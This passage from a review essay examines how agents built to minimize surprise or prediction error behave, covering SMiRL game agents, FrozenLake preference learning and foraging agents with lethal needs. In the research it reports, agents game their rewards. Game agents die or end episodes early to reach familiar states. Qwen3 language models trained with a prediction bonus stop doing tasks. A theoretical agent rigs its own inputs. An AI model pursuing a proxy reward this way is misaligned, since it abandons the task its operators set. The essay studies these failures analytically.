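*Active inference and artificial reasoning* (2025) still derives planning in the standard way, by giving the agent a prior that favours paths with low expected free energy. Other recent work tries to connect expected free energy to ordinary variational free energy by changing the agent's generative model. *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (2025) adds a preference prior, which favours desired outcomes, and epistemic priors, which favour informative situations. It proves that, with suitable epistemic priors, the variational free energy of the enlarged model equals the average expected free energy of the agent's policies plus a complexity term. The agent can then plan with the same kind of inference that it uses to perceive.

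Nuijten and van de Laar (2026), in a paper with the same title, report experiments in which the epistemic priors made agents seek information. When actions had random effects, agents that inferred a policy did better than agents that inferred a fixed plan. The method also worked in environments where existing table-based active-inference methods could not run.

This answers one of the complaints in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, because perception and planning now share an objective. But the theorem holds only if someone chooses epistemic priors that yield expected free energy. *Parameter Learning in Active Inference via Variational Message Passing* (2026) extends the method to agents that are still learning their models. One of its priors gives more probability to states in which the sensors are less ambiguous, and another to observations that would change the agent's beliefs about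 how states produce them. These priors make the agent expect informative situations, much as it is built to expect food. In the two rooms, a bonus of 0.17 nats multiplies the odds of leaving by 1.18. The paper also adds a correction for planning, because free energy would otherwise reward the agent for choosing its actions at random.

*Expected free energy as an information constraint on the Bethe Lagrangian* (2026) treats information-seeking as a constraint on planning, so a plan must yield at least a certain amount of information. The drive to explore switches off when the agent's plan already yields enough and gets stronger when it doesn't. The paper argues for a constraint because what a designer wants from planning should not count as the agent's prior knowledge.

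A minimum on information gain could get even the agent with a preference of 0.98 for "hungry" out of the dark room. For this agent, leaving carries 2.11 nats more risk than staying and yields 0.17 nats of information, so without the minimum it would leave only if information had nearly 13 times its usual weight. If the designer required at least 0.1 nats from the next hour, the agent would have to leave, because staying yields none. Once the agent had learned the odds, neither room could meet the requirement. If the designer then dropped it without changing the agent's preferences, the agent would go back to the dark room and stay hungry.

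## Game-playing agents rewarded for familiar states

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. In *SMiRL* (short for surprise minimizing reinforcement learning), Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019) put an agent into video games and simulated robot bodies and rewarded it for reaching states like those it had already seen. Unlike the agent in the two rooms, which stayed or left according to preferences an engineer had given it, this agent had no such preferences. Its reward did not refer to health, points or staying alive.

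Thornton expected an agent that only counts how often each signal arrives to look for a dark room, and SMiRL closely resembles that agent. Friston's reply doesn't apply to SMiRL, because it has no lasting expectation of light, and after enough time in the dark, darkness becomes probable under its model. Yet SMiRL agents learned to play Tetris and dodge fireballs.

### How the agent earns its reward

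The agent learns over many episodes, each of which is one play of the game. An episode goes as follows.

1. The agent starts a new record of the states it has seen and fits a probability density to it.
2. It chooses an action, and the game moves to a new state.
3. Its reward is the logarithm of the probability that the density gives to the new state, which is the state's surprise with the sign reversed.
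4. It adds the new state to the record and refits the density by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the parameters that make the record most probable.
5. Its policy, the rule that picks actions, receives the new state, the density's parameters and the number of steps so far, and the cycle repeats from step 2.

After a batch of episodes, a standard learning algorithm adjusts the policy to earn more reward. The densities are mostly crude. In Tetris, each square's probability of being filled is the share of steps in which it has been filled so far, and the reward is the sum of the log probabilities of all the squares' current states. A square that has been filled in nine of ten steps contributes −0.11 to the reward when it is filled and −2.30 when it is empty.

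Step 5 lets the agent accept surprise now for less surprise later. Suppose a robot is in a room with a faulty lamp that is on half the time, at random, and has seen it on in five of ten steps. If it stays, it can expect a reward of about −0.69 from the lamp at every step. In the next room the lamp is always on. The reward for the first step there is also −0.69, but every lit step makes the next one more probable. After 40 steps there, the robot has seen a lit lamp in 45 of 50 steps, and the reward for another is −0.11. The rewards for those 40 steps add up to about −9.6, compared with −27.7 in the first room, so the robot should move even if unfamiliar sights in the doorway reduce its reward by as much as 18 nats.

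The same lit lamp earned a reward of −0.69 at one time and −0.11 at another, and a policy given only the current state would have no input that explained the difference. If the policy is also given the density's parameters, the learning algorithm can learn that a record full of lit steps leads to higher rewards, and that an action which builds such a record may be worth an initial loss.

### Tetris, fireballs and a cliff

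Berseth and colleagues chose games and robot tasks in which things go wrong unless the agent intervenes, and they measured survival differently in each task.

| Task | Threat | Measure of survival | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetris, on a board of 4 by 10 squares | Three-square pieces pile up | Deaths per episode, a death being a column that gets too high | No deaths after 3,000 rounds of training |
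| Two Doom tasks | Enemies throw fireballs | Damage taken | The agent learned to dodge |
| Humanoid near a cliff | It starts in a random pose, sliding towards the edge at one metre per second | Share of episodes with a fall | It learned to brace itself and stop at the edge |
| Haunted house | Enemies chase the agent | Reaching a safe room behind doors that move between episodes | It got there only with an added exploration bonus |

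The experiments compared SMiRL with two curiosity methods, ICM and RND, which reward an agent for reaching states that a neural network predicts badly, and with an "oracle" that learned from the task's own reward. In Tetris, that reward was −1 for a death and 0 otherwise. SMiRL played Tetris as well as the oracle, perhaps because SMiRL's reward provides information at every step, while the oracle's changes only when the agent dies. The curiosity methods built increasingly varied piles of blocks instead of clearing rows, and their humanoids jumped off the cliff. The Tetris and Doom results are averages over six training runs, and the humanoid results are averages over twelve.

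The haunted house is the clearest test of whether an agent will accept surprise for a later benefit. To find the doors, it has to leave familiar surroundings while enemies chase it. SMiRL alone didn't explore enough to reach the safe room. When Berseth and colleagues added a bonus for visiting places the agent had rarely been, it learned to search for the doors, and its surprise was higher early in the episode and much lower afterwards. Seeing the density's parameters makes it possible for the agent to learn to accept early surprise, but it may still need some curiosity to discover the benefit.

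In another experiment, the researchers filled the record in advance with a picture of a Tetris board, and the agent arranged its blocks to match. The starting record then works like prior preferences. One picture was a checkerboard, which leaves gaps in every row and is a poor strategy for surviving in Tetris.

### What happened when the agent died

Survival in these games also depended on how the experimenters handled the end of an episode. In Doom, SMiRL agents at first learned to end the episode as soon as possible, because dying returned them to a familiar starting state. Berseth and colleagues had to train them in "god mode", in which the player can't die. Hits could no longer kill the agents, but they learned to avoid hits anyway, because explosions look unusual on the screen.

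In Tetris, agents could end the game early by quickly stacking pieces in a single tower, which also kept entropy low. The remedy was a "soft reset", which emptied the board when the stack reached the top but let the episode and the record of states continue.

The form of the reward helps to explain why the agent favoured ending the game. In Tetris, each reward is the logarithm of a probability, so it is never above zero, and ending the game early avoids further negative rewards. The robot with the lamp would score −9.6 over 40 steps in the better room, but 0 if it could switch itself off at once. The same incentive favoured the robot that stood in a corner until its battery died. A soft reset removes this incentive because the agent has to play the remaining steps anyway, with a record that mixes full and empty boards.

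The humanoid results depended less on this choice. When Berseth and colleagues made every episode the same length, even if the humanoid fell, it still learned to fall less often on the cliff and on a narrow pedestal where boxes hit it, though it had more trouble on a treadmill. But the game results show that SMiRL had no general tendency to keep itself running, since its designers had to make death impossible or make play continue after death.

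### Why disruption produces survival

A player who does nothing in Tetris soon has a full board. The piled-up pieces make the board unfamiliar and end the game, so clearing rows both lowers surprise and keeps the game going. A SMiRL agent, which is rewarded for familiar states, learns to survive in such a world because the events that threaten it are also unusual. In a calm world, doing nothing already keeps entropy low, so the agent has no incentive to learn anything else.

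Berseth and colleagues estimated how far an agent can raise or lower entropy in each game by comparing the entropy of SMiRL's states with the entropy under random play and under RND, a curiosity method. Averaged over three runs, entropy in Tetris was 17.1 under random play, 18.6 under RND and 5.2 under SMiRL, so there was much more room to lower it than to raise it. In the Atari game Berzerk, the corresponding averages were 180.0, 197.2 and 177.1, so an agent could raise entropy considerably but hardly lower it. They expected SMiRL to do poorly on most Atari games for this reason.

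Hugessen, Creus Castanyer and colleagues (2024), in *Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, built two worlds to show the contrast. One is a static maze with an exit, and the other is a field of butterflies that fly about at random. An agent that minimized surprise stood still in the maze but caught butterflies in the field, since caught butterflies stop moving. An agent that maximized surprise found the exit and avoided the butterflies. In the original Atari version of Freeway, where a chicken must cross a busy road, the surprise-minimizing agent scored zero.

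Disruption isn't enough to make an agent protect itself if its state leaves out something it needs to survive. Berseth and colleagues note that SMiRL's behaviour depends strongly on what its designers include in the state. If a robot's state leaves out its battery level, the view of an unchanging wall stays perfectly familiar while the charge runs down. Even if the state includes the battery level, a charge that stays at 10 per cent is as familiar as one that stays at 90, so a designer who wants the robot to stay well charged has to add a preference for the higher level.

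### Making the agent leave the quiet room

Rhinehart, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Information is Power*, tested SMiRL with a literal dark room. The agent could see only a small area around itself. One room was empty, and the other held two particles that moved until the agent "tagged" them. A version of SMiRL that measured surprise by what it could see often hid in the empty room.

Rhinehart and colleagues' remedy was to have the agent minimize the entropy of its beliefs about the whole world over time, including the parts it could not see. Hiding from the particles no longer helped, because the agent then became less sure where they were. Instead, it found the particles and stopped them. An agent that only sought information about the particles found and watched them but did not stop them. The remedy works only if the agent's model includes the particles, so Rhinehart and colleagues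 trained a separate policy to explore places that the model predicted badly. If nothing moved in either room, an agent that already knew this would have no more reason to act than SMiRL has in the maze.

Other researchers tried to combine raising and lowering surprise. In *Explore and Control with Adversarial Surprise*, by Fickinger, Jaques and colleagues (2021), two policies take turns controlling one body. The Control policy earns SMiRL's reward for familiar observations, and the Explore policy earns more the worse Control does on its next turn. Explore therefore supplies the disruption that a calm world lacks. In one illustration, Control learns to lock a door so that Explore can't take the body into a room full of randomly moving objects. Hugessen and colleagues object that training two opponents this way can be unstable. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *A Mixture of Surprises for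 Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, avoid the contest by training one part of the agent to maximize surprise and another to minimize it, so the designer needn't know beforehand how disorderly the world is.

Hugessen and colleagues' agent uses a simple learning rule to choose, at the start of each episode, whether it will be rewarded for raising surprise or for lowering it. The rule favours whichever option produces the larger proportional change in entropy relative to random play. They reason that an agent that changes entropy a lot must be controlling something. If random play has an entropy of 20 and the agent can lower it to 8 or raise it to 24, the scores are 0.6 for lowering and 0.2 for raising, so the rule comes to favour lowering.

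Under this rule, the agent learned to raise surprise in the maze and to lower it in Tetris, where it consistently survived for over 200 steps. It also learned to lower surprise in a large field with few butterflies, and caught more than half of them. When the field was crowded, even a random agent caught many butterflies, so the agent could change surprise more by raising it, and it learned to avoid them. Because the rule rewards control over entropy regardless of how the agent uses that control, the rule could lead the agent into danger in a world where random behaviour is safe.

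Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026), in *Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators*, object that switching between two rewards gives the learner a moving target even when the world stays the same. They use a single reward, PRIME, based on expected free energy without preferences. The agent gains reward where it can still learn how the world works and loses reward where outcomes are random. They tested it on small versions of the maze and the butterfly field, with 15 training runs per method. Another curiosity method, "Disagreement", rewards states that several learned models predict differently.

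| Agent | Butterflies caught per episode | Best success rate in the maze |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.29 | 0.00 |
| SMiRL | 2.71 | 0.01 |
| Disagreement | 1.72 | 1.00 |
| RND | 3.26 | 1.00 |
| PRIME | 3.47 | 0.79 |
| Learner with the task's own reward | 4.11 | 0.93 |

The maze figures are the highest success rates over 20 consecutive episodes, averaged over the runs. PRIME did well in both worlds, but so did RND, an ordinary curiosity method. PRIME's success in the maze also didn't last, and by the end of training it reached the exit in only 4 per cent of episodes. Furutanpey and Dustdar regard this as the predicted result, because the reward for learning vanishes once the agent knows the maze. They left a direct comparison with the switching agents to a later study.

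Nothing in the maze or the butterfly field can kill the agent, so these tests measure activity rather than survival, and an agent that leaves a quiet room out of boredom may be no safer outside.

### Prediction rewards for language models

A dark room can also appear when designers add a reward for prediction to an agent that already has a task. In *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, Wang (2026) trained Qwen3 language models to carry out household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulated world. A model earned a reward of 10 for completing a task and nothing for failing. Since success was rare at first, Wang added a small reward when the model got better at predicting its next observation, such as where it would be and whether it would see any objects. This could change an episode's total reward by at most 0.1.

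Despite that limit, every ALFWorld run that kept this reward under the standard training method collapsed. The models predicted almost perfectly, used all 50 steps allowed and completed no tasks. The 1.7-billion-parameter model reached zero success after 30 training steps, the 4-billion model after 85 and the 8-billion model after 65.

Wang traces the collapse to how the method, GRPO, compares attempts. It scores each attempt in a group by subtracting the group's average reward from the attempt's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. In a simplified example, four attempts all fail but earn 0, 0.02, 0.04 and 0.06 for prediction, and the best of them scores 1.34. If one attempt had completed the task and the rest had earned nothing, the success would have scored 1.73. A prediction bonus of 0.06 therefore counts nearly as much as the reward of 10 for completing the task. Making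 all the bonuses ten times smaller wouldn't change the failed attempts' scores, because the standard deviation would shrink by the same factor. Wang confirmed this in runs where the models still collapsed after the weight of the prediction reward was cut from 0.1 to 0.01.

When Wang removed the division by the standard deviation, the 4-billion-parameter model succeeded in 51.6 per cent of its final tests, compared with 1.0 per cent before and 49.5 per cent for ordinary training without the prediction reward. With neither the division nor the prediction reward, it reached 52.6 per cent, so rewarding prediction had not helped. In another control, a random reward that varied as much as the prediction reward, but that the model couldn't influence, cut success to 23.4 per cent without causing the same collapse. This supports Wang's view that the models were seeking predictability and that noise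 alone didn't cause the collapse. Most of the comparisons used a single run, although the prediction reward reduced performance in eleven runs in all.

The models ended up in the dark room even though they had a goal, because during the long periods when every attempt failed, only the prediction reward differed between attempts. Removing the division after a model had collapsed didn't help, and its success rate stayed at zero in all eleven later tests.

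These models had to find somewhere predictable to stay, but the idealized agent in Ring and Orseau's *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011) can alter its own inputs. The agent scores 1 when it correctly predicts its next observation and 0 otherwise. Its "delusion box" can replace input from the world before the agent observes it. Ring and Orseau argue that once the agent thinks it probably has such a box, it will program the box to produce a predictable sequence, because real observations might cause errors. The box is then a dark room that the agent can enter without moving. They then make the agent mortal by letting the world rewrite its code. This gives the agent a reason to survive, since a rewritten agent might stop using the box and predict badly for a long time. But it can see threats coming only if it lets in real observations, which bring back the risk of errors. Ring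 and Orseau call this a "cruel dilemma" and suspect that the agent may still find the box quite appealing.

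## Agents that learn their preferences on a frozen lake

Ring and Orseau's agent is drawn to its delusion box because its designers reward it only for correct predictions. Friston's reply to the dark-room problem relies on an agent that expects other things, such as light and food. Mazzaglia and colleagues list the main sources of such expectations, or prior preferences, for a machine. An engineer can write them by hand or take them from the rewards of an existing task, and an agent can learn them from an expert's demonstrations or its own experience.

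Learning preferences from experience seems closest to the free-energy principle, in which a system's characteristic states are the ones it usually occupies. Noor Sajid of University College London and co-authors including Friston tested the idea in FrozenLake, a standard task in which an agent crosses a grid of ice to fetch a Frisbee without falling into a hole.

### From rewards to preferences

In *Active inference*, Sajid, Ball and colleagues (2019) used a lake of nine squares. The agent starts in the top left corner. The Frisbee is on one of two squares, each three moves from the start, and the hole is on the other. An episode lasts at most 15 moves, and the agent scores 100 if it reaches the Frisbee. The agent's model already includes both possible layouts, so it only has to work out which one it is in.

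The researchers turned rewards into preferences by treating the score as one more thing the agent observes. They gave the Frisbee's score a log preference of +4 nats and the hole's score −4, so the agent expects the Frisbee's score about 3,000 (e^8) times as often as the hole's. If plain ice has a log preference of 0, the agent's preferences, expressed as probabilities, are 98.2 per cent for the Frisbee, 1.8 per cent for ice and 0.03 per cent for the hole.

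With these preferences the agent averaged 99.9 points on a fixed lake. It still averaged 98.9 when the researchers swapped the Frisbee and the hole five times in 500 episodes, while three reinforcement learners averaged between 64 and 66. The advantage came mainly from the agent's model, which let it infer that a swap had happened. Sajid and colleagues acknowledge that a reinforcement learner with a similar model might have done as well.

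They then varied the preferences on a fixed lake.

| Outcomes with a preference | Average score | Average moves |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.0 | 8.7 |
| Against the hole | 0 | 15.0 |
| For the Frisbee | 99.5 | 3.1 |
| For the Frisbee and against the hole | 99.5 | 3.0 |

The agent without preferences still explored, because minimizing expected free energy favors actions that provide information. But falling into the hole reveals the Frisbee's location just as well as finding the Frisbee does, so the agent had no reason to prefer one to the other. In the longer experiment, an agent without preferences averaged 50 points.

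The agent whose only preference was to avoid the hole moved in circles until its time ran out. It never learned which of the two squares was dangerous, so it avoided both. It stayed safe but never fetched the Frisbee.

### How an agent comes to prefer a hole

In a further experiment, Sajid and colleagues gave the agent no fixed preferences and let it learn them by counting outcomes. The agent starts with a count of 1 for every outcome and adds to an outcome's count each time it observes that outcome. Its preference for an outcome is that outcome's share of the total count. These counts are the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution.

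Suppose that in every episode an agent spends three steps on ice, falls into the hole and stays there for the other twelve steps. The table shows what happens as the episodes repeat. Sajid and colleagues' agent keeps separate counts for each time step, but a single set is enough to show the effect.

| Episodes so far | Counts for ice, hole and Frisbee | Preference for the hole | Surprise of the hole (nats) | Surprise of the Frisbee (nats) |
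|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 1, 1 | 0.33 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 1 | 4, 13, 1 | 0.72 | 0.33 | 2.89 |
| 10 | 31, 121, 1 | 0.79 | 0.23 | 5.03 |

If the agent compares plans only by where they end, then after one episode it is 13 times as likely to choose a plan certain to end in the hole as one certain to end at the Frisbee. After ten episodes, it is 121 times as likely. Each visit to the hole makes another more likely, so the agent has fewer and fewer chances to learn about the Frisbee.

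When a simulated agent fell into the hole first, it came to prefer holes, and when it repeatedly found the Frisbee, it came to prefer Frisbees. Sajid and colleagues phrase the hole-preferring agent's conclusion as "I am the sort of creature that enjoys spending time in holes".

Curiosity only delayed this. When agents also had to learn what each square was like, they at first preferred to visit every square. The paper reports that after five episodes they went straight to the hole, but it also reports a strong learned preference for the Frisbee's square in the same runs. It is therefore unclear which square they settled on, though in either case habit replaced exploration.

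Sajid and colleagues count the hole-seekers as successful, because in active inference the ultimate goal is to "maintain a coherent phenotype and persist over time". They also suggest that an agent's learned preferences support its viability, because it learns to prefer outcomes it can achieve. But an agent can achieve an outcome that destroys it. The hole-seekers persisted only in the sense that their behaviour stayed the same, and they could continue because the simulator put them back at the start after every episode. On a real lake, a robot might not survive its first fall.

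### A lake that keeps changing

Since repetition strengthens these preferences, a changing world might keep them weak. In *Exploration and preference satisfaction trade-off in reward-free learning*, Sajid, Tigas and colleagues (2021) tested this with an agent called Pepper on a lake of 16 by 16 squares. Pepper first trained a neural-network model of the lake. The researchers then froze the model so that only the preferences could change, and ran 50 episodes of 50 steps. After each episode, Pepper added the states it had occupied, weighted by a learning rate, to its counts.

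When Pepper plans, it draws a set of preferences at random from those that fit its counts. In the example with the hole, the standard deviation of the drawn preference for the hole falls from 0.24 at the start to 0.03 after ten episodes. An agent's preferences therefore become more precise as counts accumulate in the same place, which leaves less room for curiosity.

The researchers changed the map every 1, 10, 20 or 40 steps, or never, and ran ten agents at each setting. They measured exploration as the distance between an agent's routes in different episodes, taken from the point on one route that lay furthest from the other route. This distance is zero if the agent repeats its route exactly.

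On the unchanging lake, agents formed precise preferences and kept to a small patch. They explored most when the map changed every 20 steps, because they kept adding new states to their counts and no preference became dominant. When the map changed at every step, agents explored less. They formed two favourite locations and went straight to whichever was nearer, regardless of how the map had changed.

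Different starting places may account for part of the difference between the fixed lake and the changing ones. Agents on the fixed lake always started in the same place, whereas the others started somewhere new in each episode, which would make their routes differ even if they had identical preferences. Agents that couldn't learn preferences also explored more when the map changed. Neither point explains why exploration fell at the fastest rate of change, since those agents also had new starting places.

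Pepper could also learn preferences over scores instead of states. Most of the lake was neutral ice, so most agents learned to prefer it, although some preferred a tile that marked an intermediate goal. In a three-dimensional room with red and green floor tiles, agents learned to prefer looking at the grey walls, and an agent that started next to a wall stayed there. This is very close to the dark-room problem, and it resulted from the kind of learned preferences that were supposed to solve that problem. The room's floor kept changing, so disruption alone didn't prevent the behaviour.

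When the researchers discarded an agent's old counts every five episodes, it kept exploring, and its favourite states changed over time. But along with its bad habits, such an agent forgets good ones, including any that keep it out of danger.

A habit protects an agent whose history was safe. A robot that has spent a year on solid ice has never counted a fall, so it assigns a high risk to any route it expects to end in a hole. But the counts record what happened to a robot, not why it came to no harm. If a technician has winched a robot out of the water every evening, its counts will lead it to prefer the water, even after the technician leaves. The Pepper agents with two favourite locations show the opposite problem, because their habit stays the same while the place changes. They came to no harm because falling into a hole carried no penalty in this experiment.

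Sajid and colleagues compare such preferences to kleptomania, a habit at odds with a person's other goals. They advise against using Pepper where someone needs to control what the agent does, such as in autonomous vehicles, unless people supervise the agent while it forms its preferences.

### Four sets of preferences written by hand

An engineer who wants more control can specify the agent's preferences directly. In 2019, Sajid and colleagues presented prior preferences as a way around badly designed reward functions. Torresan and colleagues reply that writing a preference distribution amounts to designing a reward function. Their comparison of four such distributions shows that small choices matter a great deal.

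Their grid also has nine squares, but no holes. The agent starts in the top left corner and should reach the bottom right corner in four moves. Six of the 256 possible plans succeed. The agent can see where it is but has to learn what each move does.

A hard preference puts nearly all the probability on one square, while a soft preference spreads it across squares, with more on those near the goal. Two of the four designs use the same distribution at every step. The other two set a different target square for each step, which gives the agent intermediate goals. Ten agents of each kind trained for 200 episodes.

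| Preference | Intermediate goals | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| Hard | Yes | All ten agents reached the goal in every episode from the 8th onwards |
| Soft | Yes | Success still fell below 100 per cent in several episodes after the 17th |
| Hard | No | At the goal 14.2 per cent of the time |
| Soft | No | At the goal 15 per cent of the time |

If the last two figures are shares of time steps, a perfect agent would score only 20 per cent, because an episode has five time steps and the agent can't reach the goal before the last one. The agents without intermediate goals would then have succeeded in roughly three-quarters of their episodes.

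The agents with intermediate goals learned less about the grid because they settled on one of the six successful routes and rarely tried other moves. The agents without intermediate goals eventually found all six. Torresan and colleagues compared each agent's learned predictions for every move with the move's actual effect, and found that the agents without intermediate goals had learned more widely. They suggest that these agents would cope better if something blocked a route, but did not test this.

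The agents without intermediate goals also had a sharp drop in success around the 50th episode. The cause is the way they calculate risk, as the divergence between forecast and preferences. Suppose an agent has a preference of 0.92 for the goal and 0.01 for each of the other eight squares. On a familiar route, it predicts three steps on ordinary squares, with a risk of 4.61 nats each, and a last step at the goal, with a risk of 0.08. The total is 13.9 nats. If it cannot predict where an untried plan leads, it gives every square a probability of one-ninth at each step. That forecast has a risk of only 1.91 nats per step, or 7.6 over four steps, so the untried plan scores better than the route that works.

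Uncertainty about where such a plan leads also raises the plan's variational free energy, which lowers its probability, but Torresan and colleagues found that this didn't always compensate. Hard intermediate goals remove the problem, because the familiar route then matches the preferences at every step and has a total risk of 0.33 nats. An untried plan can only waste an episode in a grid without holes, but on a frozen lake an agent using the same calculation could leave a safe route for another because it didn't know where the other one led.

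### Preferences from evolution or a designer

Defenders of the theory can reply that no animal has to learn from scratch the preferences it needs to survive. Active inference equates the utility of an outcome with the logarithm of its prior probability. As *What does the free energy principle tell us about the brain?* points out, this seems odd, because someone born into poverty may consider a lack of basic goods highly probable without liking it. The equation, like Friston's reply to the dark-room problem, assumes that evolution has made us expect harmful states to be rare.

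Kanagawa and Doya (2025) ran a similar simulation in *Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship*. Their agents use reinforcement learning instead of active inference, but they inherit what they find rewarding. Prey gain energy from food, die if it runs out and reproduce when they have plenty. Each newborn gets its parent's reward weights with small random changes and must learn how to behave by itself. Kanagawa and Doya note that individuals can't learn from their own death, so an inherited fear has to make them avoid what could kill them.

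Evolution supplied some of the vital preferences. In all five runs with predators, the prey evolved to find food rewarding. In three of the runs, most prey came to find the sight of a predator unpleasant, but in the other two, most were attracted to predators. Those prey were also strongly attracted to each other. Kanagawa and Doya suggest that living in groups had made fear less necessary.

The researchers then replaced the predators with fixed pits. An agent that fell into one lost 10 units of energy, a large share for agents that usually had 10 to 20. Yet in all five reported runs, the agents evolved an attraction to the pits. Food tended to collect around the pits, so an agent that went near could gather enough to reproduce. In the run that the researchers mapped, many agents died close to a pit. Selection had favoured the weights that led to the most offspring, even though they put individual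 agents in danger. The population died out in two further runs, which the researchers left out of the results. Their analysis therefore covers only populations that persisted, just as the free-energy principle describes only systems that persist.

A designer who wants an individual robot to survive can give it high starting counts for the outcomes it needs. Suppose a lake robot starts with 1,000 counts each for ice and the Frisbee and 1 for the hole. At twelve counts per fall, it would have to fall 84 times before it preferred the hole to the Frisbee. The high counts protect the robot for a long time but not indefinitely. To make the preference permanent, the designer has to stop the robot from revising it.

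The designer may also not care whether the machine survives. *Active Inference and Human–Computer Interaction* (2024) argues that a computer's preferences should match those of its user, because the computer exists to support the user's goals. The user of a mine-clearing robot would rather lose the robot than leave a mine in the ground, so a strong preference for staying intact would make the robot worse at its job.

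In active inference, an agent by definition tries to bring about the outcomes it prefers, because its preferences are the outcomes it expects to bring about. This applies both to the agent that seeks holes and to the one that seeks the Frisbee. Torresan and colleagues point out that goal-directed behaviour doesn't emerge from minimizing free energy alone, and that someone has to specify what the agent should prefer. A lake robot tries to stay out of the water only if its designer, its ancestors or its own history has made being in the water improbable under its model.

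## Foraging agents with needs that can kill them

The agents on the frozen lake suffered no lasting harm when they fell into a hole. Other researchers have given active-inference agents simulated bodies that run down, so an agent that neglects its needs for long enough dies. The researchers also gave these agents preferences for things like food, water or a full stomach, whereas the SMiRL agents learned to survive in some games without being given any such preferences. The experiments therefore test whether minimizing free energy is enough to keep an agent alive once it has been given preferences.

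### Homeostasis and allostasis

**Homeostasis** means keeping a bodily variable near a set point by correcting deviations after they occur. **Allostasis** means predicting a need and acting on it, or moving the set point, before a deviation occurs. Drinking when thirsty is homeostatic, while drinking extra water before a desert hike is allostatic.

In active inference, whether an agent's control is homeostatic or allostatic depends on its generative model. The agent that warmed itself only once it was cold had a fixed set point of 37 degrees and no forecast, so its control was purely homeostatic. *Active interoceptive inference and the emotional brain*, by Seth and Friston (2016), treats the brain's predictions about the body as set points of this kind, which drive automatic reflexes. An agent becomes allostatic when its model has a higher level that forecasts the body's needs and shifts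 the set point to meet them. *Allostatic Self-efficacy* gives the example of strong sunlight, which heats the body at once and dehydrates it later, so a brain that can predict the dehydration can act before it begins.

Suppose a robot has a set point of 60 per cent for its battery. With homeostatic control, it drives to the charger when the charge falls below 60. With allostatic control, it might forecast a cold night and raise the set point to 90 in the afternoon. If it has 70 per cent left, it registers an error of 20 points and goes to charge, although its charge hasn't changed. With goal-directed control, the robot also compares policies, such as driving to the depot or to a nearer solar panel, which requires a model of its surroundings as well as its body. *Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI* (2026) describes a similar range of strategies in animals,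 from reflexes such as sweating to deliberate acts such as buying an umbrella.

### A stress hormone that moves the set point

Khan and Lowe (2024), in *Surprise! Using Physiological Stress for Allostatic Regulation Under the Active Inference Framework*, compared fixed and moving set points in a simulated agent with two needs, energy and company. Each need has a level between 0 and 1 and a set point of 0.7, and each level falls by 0.03 per step. The agent dies if its energy reaches zero, but not if its company level does. Food and a friend each have a 20 per cent chance of appearing at every step. The agent can eat, play or explore. Eating adds 0.4 to its energy if food is there, and playing adds 0.4 to its company level if the friend is there. Exploring guarantees that both appear at the next step.

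The agent doesn't observe the levels directly. It receives a "tummy rumble" when its energy is below the set point and a loneliness signal when its company is below the set point. It prefers to receive neither signal, and its preference against the rumble is stronger.

Khan and Lowe then added simulated cortisol, a stress hormone. Its level rises when observations become more surprising and when the agent is undecided about what to do. Cortisol moves the set point for energy, and in one version it also slows learning while stress is high. They ran each version ten times, for 300 steps per run.

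| Set point for energy | Learning about the effects of actions | Share of the run survived (± standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | No | 41 ± 7% |
| Fixed | Yes | 68 ± 7% |
| Moved by cortisol | No | 89 ± 4% |
| Moved by cortisol | Yes, at a rate set by cortisol | 96 ± 4% |

The agent with a fixed set point and no learning spent 87 per cent of its actions on play and never explored. It ate only when it was almost certain that it was hungry, and by then food might not appear in time. In the agent with cortisol but no learning, the average set point rose to 0.81, so the hunger signal came nearly four steps earlier. Food has a 59 per cent chance of appearing at least once in four steps.

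Moving the set point helped more than learning did, but the experiment doesn't show that anticipation was the reason. An agent with a fixed set point of 0.81 would also have had the earlier warning, and Khan and Lowe didn't test one. As printed, their formula lowers the set point when cortisol rises (from 0.70 to 0.64 for a rise of 0.1), but they report that it goes up, so either the formula or the description must be wrong.

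### Three needs on a small grid

Hunger was the only lethal need in that experiment. In *Two Routes to Interoceptive Prioritisation*, Grimbly, Kuske and colleagues (2026) gave an agent three competing needs, each of which could kill it. Interoception is the sensing of the body's own state.

The agent lives on a six-by-six grid with one food tile and one water tile that never run out. Its food and water reserves have levels from 0 to 10, and its oxygen reserve has levels from 0 to 6. Food and water each fall by one level per step. Eating restores food, and a drink restores a third of the water range. But the water tile submerges the agent, which lowers its oxygen by two levels per step, while each step on land restores one. The agent dies when any reserve reaches its lethal minimum.

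These rules leave very little slack. A step in the water lowers the agent's oxygen by two levels, which take two steps on land to recover. Over those three steps the agent loses three levels of water, and the drink restores about 3.3. In the long run it has to spend close to one step in three under water to avoid dying of thirst or suffocating.

Grimbly and colleagues gave the agent a correct map and told it what its moves do and how its body changes. The agent always knows where it is, and it recognizes the tile it is on 95 per cent of the time. It has to infer its reserves from three unreliable gauges with six marks each, and it learns from experience how the gauges relate to the true levels. At each step it scores every possible three-step plan by expected free energy. The score rewards information about the hidden reserves but not about how the gauges work, so the agent never explores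 to understand its body better.

The experiment compared two ways of responding to an urgent need. The first, precision routing, makes one internal gauge more accurate and increases the agent's trust in it. Normally each gauge is right 65 per cent of the time. With precision routing, the agent picks the reserve it believes is proportionally closest to its floor, and that reserve's gauge becomes right 90 per cent of the time while the other two drop to 52.5 per cent. (Precision here is the probability of a correct reading, not the inverse variance used for the cold body.)

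The other way is preference reweighting, which makes the agent prefer a resource more strongly when it believes it has less of it. The log preference for the food tile is 15 minus the food level the agent believes it has, and the same rule applies to the water tile. An agent that believes its water is at 4 gives the water tile a log preference of 11. The agent has no such preference for oxygen, because oxygen recovers by itself on land and there is no oxygen tile.

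### A decision at the water's edge

Suppose the agent is beside the water with food at 5 and water at 4, and assigns equal probability to its oxygen being at 3 or 1. Drinking would leave it with one level of oxygen if the true level is 3, but would kill it if the level is 1. The next oxygen reading suggests the level is 3.

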